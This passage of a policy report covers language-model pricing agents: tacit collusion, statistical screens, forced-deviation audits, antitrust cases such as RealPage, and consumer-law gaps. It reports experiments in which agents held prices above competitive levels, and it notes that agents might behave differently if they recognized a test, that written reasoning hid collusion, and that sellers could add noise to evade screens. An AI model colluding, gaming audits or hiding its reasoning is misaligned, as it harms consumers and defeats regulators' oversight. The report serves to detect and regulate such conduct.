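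Comparing an offer with prices elsewhere has better support, though the results are mixed. The models in TERMS-Bench lost less to a counterpart's suggestive wording when they had real products and Amazon price histories. But in the house sales that Shah and colleagues studied, o4-mini paid the maximum even though recent sales in its prompt supported a lower price, so an agent may have the right comparison and not use it. A rule outside the model that rejects any price more than, say, 5 per cent above comparable offers would not depend on the agent's judgement, but it is untested.

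Human approval is already the default in ChatGPT Wallet and at Walmart. In Affonso's simulation, overriding half of the agent's choices reduced consumers' losses by more than half but did not eliminate them. Real shoppers may do worse, because an approval screen that shows only the item and the total gives them nothing to compare the item with. Also showing the two best alternatives the agent rejected might help, but that too needs testing.

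### Price screens

An authority that suspects collusion usually starts with a screen, a statistical test for unusual patterns in prices or output. The program that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to issue penalties had four typical screens. They flagged firms that made large changes in the same direction at once, differences between firms that stayed very small over many rounds, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product.

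The test for small price differences uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Four sellers charging 1.78, 1.80, 1.80 and 1.82 have a coefficient of 0.8 per cent. A low coefficient does not by itself prove collusion, because four identical sellers at the Nash price would have an even lower one. A screen can also miss overcharging. The GPT sellers' prices in Lee's market were above the monopoly level but never settled, so a test for stable prices would not have flagged them.

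False alarms are a bigger problem when collusion is rare. Suppose 50 markets out of 1,000 are collusive, and a screen flags 80 per cent of the collusive markets and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 135 markets it flags, 95 are not collusive. An authority can therefore use a screen to decide which markets to investigate, but not which firms to punish. Firms that know the test can also add small random changes to their prices to avoid being flagged.

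Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that tests whether a firm could have earned more by charging other prices, given what its rivals charged. A seller that repeatedly passes up a profitable price cut fails the audit, but so does one that is just bad at pricing. Failing incompetent sellers may be acceptable if the aim is to protect customers, but not if it is to prove collusion.

### Testing a seller's response to a price cut

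A forced-deviation test, like the one Calvano and colleagues ran on their programs, gives better evidence of why a price is high. An authority could run one on a firm's pricing agent if it obtained the model version, the prompt, the agent's notes and the price history. The authority would restore the agent to a particular day and run many copies, half with the true history and half with a history altered to show that a rival had just cut its price. If the copies with the altered history cut their own prices and later raise them again, the agent retaliates against price cuts.

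Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the authority needs to repeat the test. If the price varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.05, running about 100 copies with each history would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reaction of 0.02 (calculated). The authority should also simulate the rival's agent for several rounds to see whether the price cut would have been profitable.

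An authority that arrives two years later may be unable to run the test, because developers retire old models. An agent might also behave differently if it recognized the test. Competing sellers normally cut prices in response to a rival's cut, so the authority has to look for a cut deeper than profit requires and a later return to the high price. Reading what the agents write can't replace the test, because *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that written reasoning alone did not reliably identify collusive sellers.

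### Why courts require an agreement

Proof of retaliation would still not establish an offence in most cases. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The European concept is broader because firms need not have settled on a plan, but it still requires some direct or indirect contact between them.

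Parallel pricing alone is usually lawful in the United States and the European Union. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit cannot rest on parallel conduct without facts that suggest an agreement. The European Court of Justice ruled in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993) that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Parallel pricing is lawful partly because innocent causes, such as a rise in costs, produce the same pattern. A remedy would also be difficult to write, because a court can order firms to stop meeting but can hardly order a petrol station to ignore a nearby competitor's prices.

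This leaves tacit collusion between separately run agents largely outside the rules on agreements. Those rules may cover agents that exchange price proposals, as some did in the auction experiments. European Commission guidelines from 2023 compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under a firm's direction, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. US companies are likewise liable for agreements their employees make on the job. No court appears to have decided whether two language models can form an agreement that none of their principals knew about.

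### When the vendor connects the sellers

Competitors can collude through a software vendor without contacting each other directly. In the *Eturas* case (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3 per cent. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. But using the same software is not enough by itself to establish collusion. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data.

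Pooled data was central to the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued in 2024, alleging that landlords aligned their rents by sharing private information through the software. The Star's *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating through software. The judgment, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, cites both Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 2, which covers monopolization. Fortune (2025) notes that RealPage's clients did not have to follow its recommendations, so the case did not depend on the software setting rents.

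RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data once the data is a year old, and it accepted three years of outside monitoring. According to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), its models may not cover an area smaller than a state, and it pays no financial penalty. The court approved the deal in May 2026, although the summary in MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval preliminary.

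Landlords who used the software faced claims too. A judge gave final approval to a settlement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). By July the court had entered a final judgment against another landlord, LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust*, 2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines sensitive information to include property-specific data "whether past, present, or prospective".

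The restrictions still permit a great deal. In a related judgment, the U.S. Department of Justice treats asking rents given to any prospective tenant as public, and data can count as public even if access requires a paid subscription. A language-model agent could read such rents and respond to them without breaching these terms. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

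### State laws on pricing algorithms

California and New York have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

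The definition is wide enough that a general language model might qualify if two shops gave it each other's prices. But the ban on using such an algorithm still depends on an agreement, so two shops whose agents learn separately to avoid price wars would probably not break it.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects rents or lease terms from several owners, analyses them and recommends prices, and it treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on those recommendations as having agreed not to compete. Unlike the RealPage settlement, it also covers public data. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts lawful speech. Because the law defines certain uses of software as an agreement, it removes much of the difficulty of proving one, but only for landlords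 who rely on a common service.

### Could a prompt be evidence?

An instruction such as "never start a price war" is lawful by itself when it is a firm's own policy, but it could help prove a conspiracy if competitors had agreed to use it. US prosecutors made a similar case in 2015 against David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon and pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with rivals and writing code to carry out the agreement. If a consultant sold the same prompt to several competitors, and each knew that the others had it, the case would be closer to *Eturas*.

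Prompts with harmless wording are a harder problem. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose how much to make of two products. The agents divided the products completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but had only partly specialized after five when it was about dominating the competition. The test lasted ten rounds per prompt and shows little about how often this would happen. But it is consistent with the findings of Fish and colleagues, who saw a much larger effect of wording, and neither set of instructions would show that a firm intended to collude.

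### When an agent misleads a consumer's agent

Consumer law applies to manipulation more easily than competition law applies to tacit collusion, because it does not require an agreement between sellers. US law bans deceptive practices and EU law bans misleading ones, and neither exempts a business because software wrote the message. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer about a refund. A seller would probably also be responsible if its agent falsely claimed that there was another buyer.

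It is less clear how these rules apply when the party misled is also software. Regulators ask whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer. A false claim that changes an agent's decision costs the agent's principal money, just as if the principal had read it. Accurate keywords that exploit an agent's habits are harder to classify, because a person might not notice them. The law is clearer on selling the top place in a list. EU law already requires platforms to disclose paid rankings, though disclosure helps only if the agent takes it into account.

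Consumers usually cannot escape a bad deal by saying that their agent made it. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases from businesses within 14 days without giving a reason, but this doesn't protect someone who never learns that a better price existed.

### Are new rules needed?

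Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose the prompts they use for pricing and to test different wordings in simulations before deployment. They also want the authorities to say when similar prompts create a legal risk, and to provide safe harbours (conditions under which a firm can be sure it is acting lawfully). The strongest support for their position is the gap in the law on agreements. In experiments, agents have kept prices high without messages, shared data or suspicious instructions, and customers who overpay for that reason have no one to sue.

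There are also arguments against new rules. Existing law covers agents that fix prices by message, and it has already been used against a software vendor and its users in the RealPage case. Authorities can demand prompts and records in an investigation even if firms have no general duty to disclose them. Nobody has yet shown that language models collude tacitly in a real market, and in the laboratory, changing the prompt's wording, adding a seller or giving the agents less information often lowers prices. A ban on high prices that agents reach independently would also require courts to decide what the competitive price is, which is difficult even in a simulation with known costs.

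The evidence supports a duty to keep records better than it supports a ban on tacit collusion. If firms had to store each pricing agent's prompt, model version, notes and price history, and developers had to keep retired models available to investigators, an authority could run a forced-deviation test years later. Authorities could then find out how common tacit collusion is before legislators decide whether to prohibit it.
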